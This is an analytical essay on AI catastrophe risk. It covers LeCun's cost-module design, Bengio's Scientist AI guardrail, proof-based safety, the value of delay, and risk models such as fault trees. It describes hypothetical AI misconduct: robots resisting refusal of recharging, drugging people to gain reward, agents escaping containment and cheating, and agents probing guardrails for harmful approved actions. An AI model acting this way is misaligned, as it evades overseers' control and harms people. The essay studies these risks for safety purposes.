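In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) argued that LeCun's paper skips the hardest part, which is what code to put in the intrinsic cost. The paper's examples include hunger, pain and curiosity. A robot that dislikes a low battery has a reason to make sure people can't refuse to recharge it, and a curious robot has a reason to stop them from keeping it somewhere boring. Removing these three drives wouldn't be enough, because instrumental convergence also applies to useful aims, such as designing a better solar cell.

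The paper also mentions drives that should make the system kind, but only in a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how they would work. In his version, people rate video clips for whether anyone nearby is happy, in pain or praising the robot. Developers train a network to predict these ratings, freeze it and put it in the cost module. As with brain-like AGI, the robot could score well by drugging people.

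Two other weaknesses of brain-like AGI carry over. The frozen network can misjudge unfamiliar scenes, and the critic can misjudge untried plans. For example, a robot that enjoyed films of happy people might start editing its own films and find that some odd visual texture scores higher than any real person.

One reader replied that the cost module would receive the world model's summary of a scene instead of raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might reduce the network's mistakes, but not the critic's. It would also create a new problem, because the summaries would change as the world model learned, while the cost module has to stay fixed. Another reader suggested slowing the world model's learning until it hardly changed over five years, to give people time to keep up. That might work, but the system would then have trouble learning on the job, which is one of the main things critics say language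 models can't do.

The second reader's longer reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), proposed changes to LeCun's design, including an "altruism controller". It conceded that the modified system would not be provably safe, but noted that the same is true of training on human ratings and most other practical methods. This is a fair defense against anyone who demands certainty, but it gives up the claim that LeCun's design is safer than the methods he criticizes.

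LeCun generally answers such worries by saying that intelligence doesn't create a desire to dominate, and that engineers can add safeguards that let people recover when something goes wrong. Byrnes's argument assumes only that a system has ordinary aims, such as a full battery, not a desire to dominate. Safeguards are a better answer, if systems improve slowly enough for engineers to learn from their mistakes.

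Byrnes agrees that the problem is probably solvable, since people have something like an intrinsic cost and are often kind. But he compares LeCun's paper to a plan to breed a new intelligent species and work out later whether it will care about us. He thinks other work on such a project should stop until somebody has an answer. A defender of LeCun could reply that cost terms will be easier to test once researchers have a system to test them on.

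LeCun's group has built an early world model called V-JEPA 2, trained on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of video from robots. It controlled robot arms in two laboratories and planned how to pick up and place objects without any training for that task. These results are good evidence that planning with a learned world model works on simple problems. They hardly test the proposed safety guardrails, because getting around them would not help a robot arm move a cup.

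A careless builder could easily leave the guardrails out. The intrinsic cost is immutable for the running system, but whoever writes the code can delete any term and keep the planner, which would then have fewer restrictions on how it finishes a task. In the paper's design, the configurator can also adjust the intrinsic cost for different tasks, so even a careful builder would have to make sure that the configurator can't weaken the guardrails.

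### Bengio wants AI that predicts without acting

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton, wants to remove AI systems' goals instead of choosing better ones. In a September 2026 essay, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he pointed to agents that had escaped containment to cheat and had "coordinated toward goals nobody had specified". He proposes Scientist AI, which would explain the world and answer questions about it without trying to change it.

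*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to act, and goals. The paper proposes Scientist AI, which would be intelligent but have very little ability to act and no goals. It has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data and weighs them by how probable they are. An inference machine then uses the theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. If several theories fit the data, the estimate should reflect all of them, so the system doesn't become overconfident in one.

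A language model trained on the sentence "AI will never surpass humans" learns to write sentences like it. Scientist AI would instead record only that somebody wrote the sentence, then estimate separately whether it is true and why the author might have written it. It could learn that people lie, and predict when they will, without learning to lie itself.

Byrnes thinks language models are fairly nice because they imitate people, while Bengio thinks imitation is one of the ways they pick up drives such as self-preservation. They could both be right, since human writing contains both kindness and selfishness. But Byrnes worries about losing the kindness, and Bengio hopes that a system with no drives won't need it.

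Even a system that only answers questions can affect the world. A forecast that a bank will fail can make customers withdraw their money, so a forecast of failure or of survival might come true if it is announced. If the system had a goal that depended on the outcome, it could choose the forecast that served that goal. One remedy is to ask what would happen in a world where Scientist AI didn't exist. Another is to leave the choice to a separate program with explicit rules that people can inspect.

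Scientist AI's main safety use would be as a guardrail for other AI. An agent proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the chance that it will cause a specified harm, and the software blocks the action if the chance is too high. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent proposing to deploy a software patch, and treats Scientist AI as one component that still needs independent verification and operational controls around it.

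### How likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor

Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed argument so far for Scientist AI's safety in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They require that training never reward the predictor for the consequences of its answers. The predictor may learn to predict that an action would cause a disaster, but developers may not choose one version over another because its answers led to better results, even if those results were safer.

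They call a predictor dangerous if using it, even with the guardrail in place, would raise the odds of a chosen harm by more than a set amount. They then group predictors by how well they score in training, and prove that

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, when the networks are random. C is the most that training can multiply that share within a group. If R is one in a million and C is 100, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most 1 in 10,000. If R stays the same but C is a million, the chance could be as high as 100%, so the formula doesn't limit the risk.

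The proof is short, and the hard part is showing that R and C are small. The argument for a small R is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In one example, a guardrail monitoring a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 important messages for each of 100 users before the harm occurred. If each error had an independent 1 in 100 chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be (1/100)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

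Bengio and Richardson's team say that this number is only illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence. But a neural network's errors often have a common cause. A single flaw that made the predictor underrate one kind of manipulation could lead it to misjudge all 10,000 messages, and that would be as likely as the flaw itself. The argument about C is that training shouldn't favor dangerous predictors, because the consequences of their answers never affect it. This is plausible, but nobody can calculate either number directly. Experiments could refute a claim that R is small, but they couldn't confirm it on their own.

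The theorem also doesn't cover errors caused by too little data, misuse of the predictor, agents that developers build on top of it, or interactions between several predictors. The paper specifies what the program that sorts claims from facts must do, but doesn't provide a finished version. Somebody still has to define the harm. The paper grants that a definition that holds up under optimization might by itself solve the alignment problem, but argues that Scientist AI can work with a rougher one because the predictor isn't trained to pursue it.

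Scientist AI has an advantage over LeCun's planner, which searches for whatever its cost function rates well. The advantage shrinks when Scientist AI is used as a guardrail for an agent, because the agent may search for harmful actions that the guardrail approves. The 2025 paper therefore requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so LawZero would have to keep up with the leading AI companies.

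LawZero's Scientist AI is still a long way from completion. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, from November 2026, reports that LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropists and plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. These will begin as guardrails for systems such as Claude and Gemini. LawZero's 2025 plan was to make an early guardrail by further training an existing leading model, and to train a true Scientist AI from scratch later. A good demonstration in 2027 might therefore be evidence about a modified language model more than about the design that the theorem describes.

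### Other people may build agents anyway

A common objection to Scientist AI is that somebody else will build agents, because agents are more useful. A company that wants software to run its warehouse needs something that can act, and it will buy from a developer that offers that. Bengio and Cohen's team accept that this may happen, which is why they also designed Scientist AI to work as a guardrail. As a guardrail, it doesn't have to compete with agents, but it protects people only from agents whose owners install it.

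Someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, having other software carry out the answer, and telling it what happened. The system would still be answering questions honestly, but together with the other software it would pursue the goal. A guardrail could block answers to dangerous questions, but a builder with a copy of the system could remove it. The 2025 paper says that technical solutions alone can't deal with these risks, and calls for laws and international treaties. In September 2026, Bengio asked for guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls, according to BNN Bloomberg's *'We're losing control,' Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026).

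The leading companies have shown little interest in designs of this kind. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Only two were about making AI safe by design, and the three researchers didn't expect the companies to gain much more incentive to work on it. The count is more than two years old and excludes unpublished work, but it supports the worry that a safe design would have to come from people outside these companies, who have much less money.

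### Proofs that a system stays within limits

Another group of researchers wants guarantees like those that engineers give for aircraft and nuclear power plants. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches with three parts:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A **safety specification** states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
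- A **verifier** proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or proves a limit on how likely it is to fail.

The approach doesn't depend on how the system was built or where its goals came from. It would apply to a language model, LeCun's planner or something nobody has invented, as long as the verifier can check what the system does. If the approach succeeded, it would therefore lower the conditional risk on every path, not only the one where language models fail.

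Dalrymple and Skalse's team thinks testing can't provide this much confidence. Testers spent months on ChatGPT before its release, and users got around its protections within a day. The team compares AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

A proof holds only if the world model is right. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. LeCun used the same formula to argue against language models. Over 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37% if ε = 0.001 and 99.9% if ε = 0.000001.

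Dalrymple and Skalse's team argue against the objection that no model could ever describe the world well enough. An AI can carry out a complicated plan to take over only if the world is predictable enough for such plans to work, they say, so a good enough model should be possible. That doesn't quite follow, because the AI needs to find only one plan that works, while the verifier has to rule out every harmful result.

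Specifying harm is at least as difficult. Engineers can already write rules that keep a drone inside a safe region or stop two robots from colliding. It is harder to write a rule that stops a chatbot from giving harmful advice. Whether advice to leave a job is harmful depends on the person's savings, health and prospects, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Developers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. They could also have a neural network recognize harm, but then the proof would depend on that network identifying harm correctly.

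*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no program can correctly judge the safety of every possible agent. For any program that labels agents "safe" or "unsafe", we can build an agent that runs the program on itself. The agent makes a harmless request if the label is "unsafe" and a dangerous one if it is "safe", so the program is wrong about this agent.

The paper goes too far when it adds that testing only a limited set of agents doesn't help because someone has to decide which agents belong in the set. Programmers regularly prove things about particular programs, although no method works for all of them. A developer can design an agent to be easy to check and refuse to run any agent without a proof. This rule would reject many safe agents, which is a real drawback, but it wouldn't have to approve any dangerous ones.

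So far, guarantees of this kind exist for narrow systems such as flight controllers, but not for general agents. Proofs have become easier to produce now that AI can work with proof checkers such as Lean, but Lean can't check whether a specification captures what people mean by harm. Dalrymple wrote the paper while at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, whose Safeguarded AI program pursued the same idea. The agency also supported the 2026 work on Scientist AI.

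A careless builder could skip the proof, and Dalrymple and Skalse's team say that technical solutions aren't enough unless people use them globally. But proofs have an advantage, because other people can check them. A government could refuse to license a powerful system that lacked a proof, while it would have trouble telling whether a company's cost function contained working guardrails.

### What a forecast of a safe successor has to include

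A critic who expects one of these designs to replace language models still has to show three things before we should lower the conditional risk. The design must be powerful enough to be AGI and safe at that level. It must arrive before dangerous alternatives, or be able to beat or contain them. And people must keep using it without removing what makes it safe.

Let q be the probability that all three happen. The conditional risk on the successor path is then

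q × (risk with the safe design) + (1 − q) × (risk without it)

For illustration, suppose the risk is 2% with the safe design and 20% without it. This table gives each condition the same probability, assuming the earlier conditions hold.

| Probability of each condition | Probability of all three (q) | Conditional risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 18% |
| 70% | 34% | 14% |
| 90% | 73% | 7% |

Someone who thinks each condition is as likely as not should therefore lower their estimate by only about two percentage points. A guardrail that many companies adopted could help even if others didn't use it. But the developers with the weakest safeguards matter a great deal if a single uncontrolled system could cause a catastrophe.

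The last condition gets harder to meet as time passes. If there were a 2% chance each year that some major developer dropped the safe part, the chance that none would do so in twenty years would be 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. A forecaster who expects better odds needs a reason why dropping it would be unprofitable, illegal or difficult.

A proposed successor can also increase the risk if its builders make it powerful but not safe. If LeCun is right about world models but wrong about guardrails, AMI Labs could help create a system much like the one Byrnes fears. Suppose this possibility raised the risk without a working safe design from 20% to 30%. With a 50% chance for each condition, the conditional risk would be about 27%, which is higher than if nobody had proposed a safe successor.

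## Work out what a delay is worth

If language models stall, AGI will probably arrive later. This lowers the risk that AGI ever causes a catastrophe only if AGI is safer when it comes. To judge what a delay is worth, we need to estimate how long it will last and how each year of waiting changes the risk.

### How long until the next big advance

Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that Scott Alexander uses in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, follows from the assumption that today is a random moment in the gap between the last big advance and the next. If the last advance happened a years ago and the whole gap lasts L years, the fraction of the gap that has passed, a/L, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1.

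The next advance is more than t years away if L is greater than a + t, which means that a/L is less than a/(a + t). A random number between 0 and 1 has exactly an a/(a + t) chance of being that small, so

P(the wait is longer than t years) = a / (a + t)

This equals one half when t = a, so the median wait is as long as the time that has already passed. It equals three quarters when t = a/3 and one quarter when t = 3a.

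| Next advance | Last one of that size | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As big as the transformer | 9 years ago | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| As big as deep learning | 16 years ago | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

Alexander accepts a 25% chance of another transformer within three years. The rule behind that estimate also gives a 25% chance that it takes more than 27 years, a 5% chance that it takes less than six months, and a 5% chance that it takes more than 171 years. The range is this wide because the rule uses only the age of the last advance.

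Today may also be an unusual moment, since AI has never had so many researchers. Alexander thinks growth in the number of researchers usually makes up for discoveries getting harder, and that the current growth is fast enough to make the rule "a useful upper bound" on the wait. That is too confident. On his own list of advances, the multi-layer perceptron dates from 1967 and deep learning from 2010. Somebody who applied the rule in 1983 would have got a median date of 1999, eleven years too early. The rule did allow for this, since it gave a 37% chance of a wait at least that long, but it was clearly not an upper bound. (The field was tiny in 1983, so Alexander could reasonably expect a shorter wait this time.)

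The next advance as big as the transformer may also not be the one AGI needs. If it has a 50% chance of being the right one, the chance of finding what AGI needs within nine years falls from 50% to not much more than 25%. But the right advance may already exist. ChatGPT came out five years after the transformer, so a method from 2024 could be just as important without anyone having noticed.

Once somebody finds a good method, developers still have to scale it up. Alexander points out that scaling took most of those five years and that companies now have the computing power ready. He also expects that if language models stopped improving, companies would spend a few months trying alternatives they already had, and progress would then continue at its old pace. This assumes that one of those alternatives works, and if one does, there would be hardly any delay to estimate.

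### Whether AI could find its own successor

Even if language models stop improving, they could help researchers find a replacement, which would shorten the delay. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

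In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, told an interviewer that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

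The two companies' figures are less contradictory than they look, because a share of the work is different from a rate of progress. If Claude finished its 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, a project would take 74% of the original time, so progress would be 1.35 times as fast. In a March poll, Anthropic's research staff estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. But Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that people would have to work about five times faster for AI progress to double.

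The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's main estimate, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, although METR would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

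Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well it supports these estimates.

If the search for a new paradigm also went twice as fast from now on, the median wait for an advance comparable to the transformer would fall from 9 years to 4.5. At 1.4 times the old speed, it would be about 6.4 years. Such speedups are doubtful, because inventing a new kind of AI is not a well-specified task.

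Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes tests of both kinds of work. When the company asked Claude to speed up a small training program, an April 2026 model made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Choosing what to try next is harder. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and a second copy of Claude rated the model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the second copy rated the model's suggestion better only about 20% of the time.

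So AI could greatly shorten the delay if the missing idea is already in somebody's paper and only needs testing. It would probably help less if someone still has to come up with the idea.

AI might also speed up alignment research. In one Anthropic project, AI agents worked on how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97% of the performance lost to weak supervision, while two human researchers recovered about 23% in a week. But the agents' method didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring. If AI doubled the speed of both kinds of research, 4.5 years of alignment research would achieve as much as nine years do now, but legislatures and treaty negotiators would still have only 4.5 years.

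### What extra years could buy

Few people have tried to estimate how the risk depends on when AGI arrives. elifland (2022) knew of no earlier survey on the question when asking for such estimates in *Forecasting thread*.

McAleese roughly estimated the value of a delay in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022). He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. At that rate, the problem would take roughly fifty years to solve. He expected the risk to fall fairly steadily because, although researchers would solve the easy problems first, more people would join them and they would learn more about which AI techniques will matter.

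Other dangers continue during a delay. McAleese distinguishes state risks, such as nuclear war, which build up for as long as the world stays vulnerable, from step risks, which come all at once with a new technology. A well-aligned superintelligence could protect people from both, which is the main argument for hurrying. Using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, he puts state risks at only about 0.003 percentage points a year. Engineered pandemics and other new technologies add about 8% over the century, or roughly 0.08 points a year if we spread that evenly. On these numbers, waiting clearly lowers the total risk if alignment research reduces AI risk by anything close to one point a year.

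Extra years could also help institutions and the public. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. In slides of the same title, Narayanan divides the process into stages. Language models are a new method, an AI code editor is a product that uses it, and individuals who make simple apps with the editor are early adopters. Organizations and habits adapt only later. Each stage takes time, because companies have to reorganize their work and deal with regulation.

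Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to use this time to build resilience, meaning many separate defenses spread across society. They think trying to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. In a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they warn that policymakers who don't invest in resilience may have to take more onerous and less effective measures later.

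Narayanan and Kapoor's view gives a good reason to expect the job market to change slowly. It is less reassuring about misuse, since a criminal doesn't have to wait for companies to reorganize. They recognize this difference and make a separate argument about misuse, based on resilience.

It is also unclear whether a successor would spread as slowly. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes argues that brain-like AGI wouldn't need anyone to adapt it to each new job. He says economists expect people to do this work, while many AI researchers expect AI to do it. He compares brain-like AGI to a person who takes the controls of an unfamiliar robot and gets much better at operating it within a few hours. If he is right, decades of getting used to chatbots would be poor preparation for brain-like AGI, though some kinds of resilience, such as secure software and defenses against pandemics, would still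 help.

### How waiting could make AGI more dangerous

An overhang builds up when computing power keeps improving but nobody has a method that can use it to build AGI. If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $1 billion at the start would cost about $5.5 million fifteen years later. The first developer to find the right method could then scale it up very quickly, and many others could afford to copy it.

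McAleese worries most about the number of developers. More of them would make racing worse and agreements harder. A small team may also have no safety staff and be hard for inspectors to find. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, adds that a sudden jump would deprive people of the chance to learn from living with weaker AI.

The future size of the overhang depends on investment. If language models disappointed investors, companies would buy fewer chips and hardware might improve more slowly, but existing data centers would keep working for years. Alexander's remark that companies have "already scaled up" describes an overhang that exists now. He uses it to argue that a new paradigm would arrive quickly, but it is also a reason to think the arrival could be dangerous.

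Much of the alignment research done during a delay might also concern the wrong systems. Bostrom expects only moderate progress before AGI exists, because researchers won't know its exact algorithms. Once they have the real system, they can run it in restricted environments, look for ways it fails and use it to help with their work. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for about another year before the work slows down. The delay implied by doubts about language models would come before AGI exists, when a year of research would achieve less than it would just afterward.

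Finally, a long stall could make people complacent. Bostrom warns that if calls for a pause fail and no catastrophe follows, people may stop listening to those who warned of danger. The same could happen if experts warn of a catastrophe by 2030 and chatbots in 2035 are only slightly better than today's. Governments might then cut funding for alignment research just before somebody finds the successor to today's methods.

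### How long it is worth waiting

Bostrom calculates the best time to launch AGI by comparing the risk of launching with the cost of waiting. He counts only the interests of people alive today. If p₀ is the risk of catastrophe now and safety work reduces it at a continuous rate r, the best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here m₀ is today's yearly death rate, which he sets at 1/40, and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, which he sets at 1/1,400 because he expects superintelligence to cure aging. If the formula gives a negative number, he would launch immediately.

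If the risk of catastrophe starts at 20% and falls by 3% of its current value each year, the best delay under Bostrom's formula is zero. In his model, about 2.5% of the people alive today would die during a year of waiting, while the risk would fall by only 0.6 percentage points. If the risk fell by 10% a year instead, the best delay would be about eight months. With the same 10% decline and a starting risk of 50%, it would be about nine years.

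The answer is completely different if the aim is to minimize the chance of an existential catastrophe. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the one-time risk of launching AGI with other existential risks that build up every year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of safety work reduces the AGI risk by more than the other risks add that year. If the other risks add 0.08 percentage points a year and the AGI risk starts at 20% and keeps falling by 3% of its current level each year, waiting remains worthwhile for more than sixty years.

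So two people could agree on every probability and still disagree by decades about when to launch. Bostrom explicitly leaves future generations out of his analysis, so his result doesn't show that a delay wouldn't reduce existential risk. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. But Bostrom summarizes his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to AGI and then being prepared to pause briefly before deploying it widely.

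### The difference between a stall and a pause

In a pause, developers who could continue decide to stop, usually because they worry about safety. They can choose a time when alignment researchers have a powerful system to study, then continue or wait longer depending on the test results. In a stall, developers want to continue but don't know how. They will probably spend the time looking for a successor to current methods, and nobody can choose when they will find one.

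Anthropic considers a stall as one of three possible futures. It might happen because good research judgment requires a new idea, such as a replacement for the transformer. The company thinks this would give governments and societies the most time to adapt, but considers it unlikely because none of the capabilities it measures has stopped improving. (It also has a strong commercial interest in people believing this.)

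An effective pause would be very hard to arrange. Anthropic says that several leading labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and anyone who secretly continued could take the lead. Bostrom is more optimistic about a leading developer using its lead to take extra precautions. That wouldn't require a treaty, but it could last only until a competitor caught up, and current leads are a few months at most.

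A stall avoids some of these problems. Nobody can cheat on it, it doesn't need a powerful agency to enforce it, and it doesn't drive AI research into secret military programs. If governments and researchers use the time as well as they would use a pause, a stall could be just as valuable. But they would have to do this while AI seemed less impressive and less urgent than people had expected.

### Work through a fifteen-year delay

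Suppose AGI would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrived now. If good preparation reduces the risk by 3% of its current value each year, a fifteen-year delay brings it down to

20% × 0.97¹⁵ ≈ 12.7%

If AGI turns out to be very different from language models, most of this preparation may not transfer. If the risk then falls by only 1% a year, it will still be 17.2% after fifteen years.

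The waiting-time rule gives a 37.5% chance that another advance like the transformer will take more than fifteen years. This table also shows the risk after the rule's quartiles of 3, 9 and 27 years.

| Length of the delay | Risk if it falls 3% a year | Risk if it falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 18.3% | 19.4% |
| 9 years | 15.2% | 18.3% |
| 15 years | 12.7% | 17.2% |
| 27 years | 8.8% | 15.2% |

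None of these figures includes an overhang. If computing power that built up over the fifteen years raised the final risk by a quarter, from 17.2% to 21.5%, the delay would have made AGI more dangerous than if it had arrived immediately.

The quarter is a guess, but we can calculate how much the overhang would have to raise the risk to cancel out the benefit of preparation. If preparation lowers the risk by 1% a year, the fifteen-year delay is harmful when the overhang raises the final risk by more than about 16%. At 3% a year, the threshold is 58%. Someone who thinks a delay would help has to argue either that a lot of the preparation will transfer or that the overhang will be small.

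A short pause before deployment could make up for much of a badly used delay. Suppose developers build the successor when the risk is 21.5%, then study it for a year before deploying it. If that year cuts the risk by 30%, the risk falls to about 15%. At a rate of 1% a year, the same reduction would take around 35 years. But the overhang would make the pause harder to arrange, because more developers could afford to build the system and all of them would have to wait.

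## Combine the paths into one estimate

The sum over paths produces one estimate from judgments about how likely language models are to become AGI, what might replace them, and how dangerous each possibility would be. The estimate makes sense only if all the judgments concern the same outcome and the same date.

### The procedure

1. Choose an outcome and a date. Here they are an AI catastrophe and the end of 2100.
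2. List the paths so that exactly one of them will turn out to be true.
3. Give each path a probability, or weight, and make sure the weights add up to 100%.
4. Estimate the conditional risk of each path for the chosen outcome and date.
5. Multiply each weight by its conditional risk and add up the results.
6. Change one number at a time and see how far the total moves.

The paths must be mutually exclusive, or their sum will count some futures twice. Suppose language models have a 40% chance of becoming AGI this century and other deep learning has an independent 30% chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 58%, not the 70% we get by adding. We can avoid this by defining each path by the first AGI to arrive, since only one kind can be first.

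The conditional risk then has to cover everything that happens on that path until 2100. If a language-model AGI invented the brain-like kind, as Steven Byrnes thinks it might, any catastrophe that followed would count toward the risk of the language-model path, because the first AGI was a language model. An attack by terrorists using a weaker model ten years before AGI would also count.

### Barrett and Baum's fault tree

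*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) tries to map the routes to an AI catastrophe using a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to study how a nuclear power plant could fail. It has the accident at the top and branches down to the events that could cause it. An AND gate means that all the events below it have to happen, and an OR gate means that one is enough.

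In their tree, a superintelligence causes a catastrophe only if six conditions all hold:

- AI can become superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself.
- People build a "seed" AI that is able to start doing this.
- Attempts to contain the AI fail.
- Attempts to give it safe goals fail.
- The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

The seed AI could be roughly as intelligent as a person in every respect, or below human level at most things but very good at AI research. It could also copy some of the brain's workings, or be a digital emulation of a whole brain. Barrett and Baum added a catch-all branch for designs nobody had thought of, which was wise because they were writing a year before the transformer appeared. A language model excellent at AI research would still fit into their tree.

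They gave no probabilities, because they thought too many of the numbers were highly uncertain. In places they weren't sure how the events combined. They listed four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into a seed AI, but didn't know whether one would be enough or developers would need all four. If each measure has an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance of overall failure is about 6% (0.5⁴) if one success is enough, and about 94% if all four have to work.

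The tree also covers only part of the total risk of an AI catastrophe. It includes AI that improves itself until it far exceeds people, but not terrorists with a capable chatbot, or companies and governments that gradually hand over control to many AI systems. Barrett and Baum also assumed, for the sake of the analysis, that humanity's loss of control over its own destiny would not in itself be a catastrophe, whereas the definition used here includes a permanent loss of control.

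### The MTAIR model

The *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) turned a larger map of the same debate into software that accepts probabilities as inputs. It has separate routes to what it calls high-level machine intelligence, which is close to AGI. These include deep learning with ordinary improvements, hybrids of neural networks and symbolic AI, methods based on cognitive science, artificial evolution, several ways of imitating the brain, and a catch-all for other methods.

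A critic can express a doubt precisely in a model like this. Gary Marcus could lower the chance that deep learning succeeds on its own and raise the chance that hybrids succeed, without changing anything else. In the model, AGI arrives when the first route succeeds, so removing a route delays AGI only if that route would have been first.

Taking the earliest date can bias the estimate. If someone forecasts seven routes and makes independent mistakes, the route with the earliest date is likely to be one they forecast too early. But each route needs both hardware and software, and whichever they expect to arrive last is likely to be one they forecast too late. The project's researchers knew about both biases and weren't sure which was larger.

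*Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence*, which explains the final part of the model, treats safety research as more likely to keep ahead of capabilities if early AGI learns by imitating people or emulates human brains, and misalignment as more likely if progress is fast. This is a good reason to give each path its own conditional risk instead of multiplying the chance of AGI by a single figure.

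Unlike the fault tree, the MTAIR model includes people deliberately using aligned AI to cause a catastrophe, and a gradual loss of control to many competing systems. Its makers acknowledged that its logic was too binary and that it ignored the possibility of recovering from a temporary loss of control. They were still planning how to collect probabilities from experts. So, like the fault tree, it is useful for checking that a list of paths is complete, but it doesn't supply their probabilities.

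### Forecasters who disagree about danger

We can take numbers from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2024 Forecasting Research Institute study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. The study brought together eleven people skeptical of AI risk and eleven concerned about it. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were experts recommended by the foundation that paid for the study and by others in the effective altruism community. For eight weeks in spring 2023, the two groups read background material, made forecasts and argued with each other. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

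Two months of argument barely narrowed the gap between the skeptics and the concerned participants. The skeptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

The two groups agreed almost exactly about whether powerful AI would arrive. They defined it as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The skeptics' median was a 90% chance by 2100, and the concerned group's was 88%. If nearly all of the risk comes from such AI, their conditional risks were roughly

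skeptics: 0.12% / 90% ≈ 0.13%

concerned: 20% / 88% ≈ 23%

These medians differ by a factor of more than 150, though dividing one median by another is a crude comparison. The weights account for almost none of the difference.

One of the skeptics expected that AI would need conceptual breakthroughs to get beyond pattern matching. Two said in interviews that they expected limited gains from reading text, so they would change their views on AI progress if AI could learn from sensory data as people do. LeCun makes a very similar argument. Despite these doubts about current AI, the skeptics as a group thought powerful AI was very likely this century.

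The skeptics' low estimates depended on other beliefs. They thought AI might remain a tool, that robots would develop slowly, and that dangerous goals were possible but no more likely than many harmless ones. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, while the concerned group gave 4%. Their 0.12% estimate is therefore not evidence that doubts about language models make AI safe.

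### The outcome and the date change the disagreement

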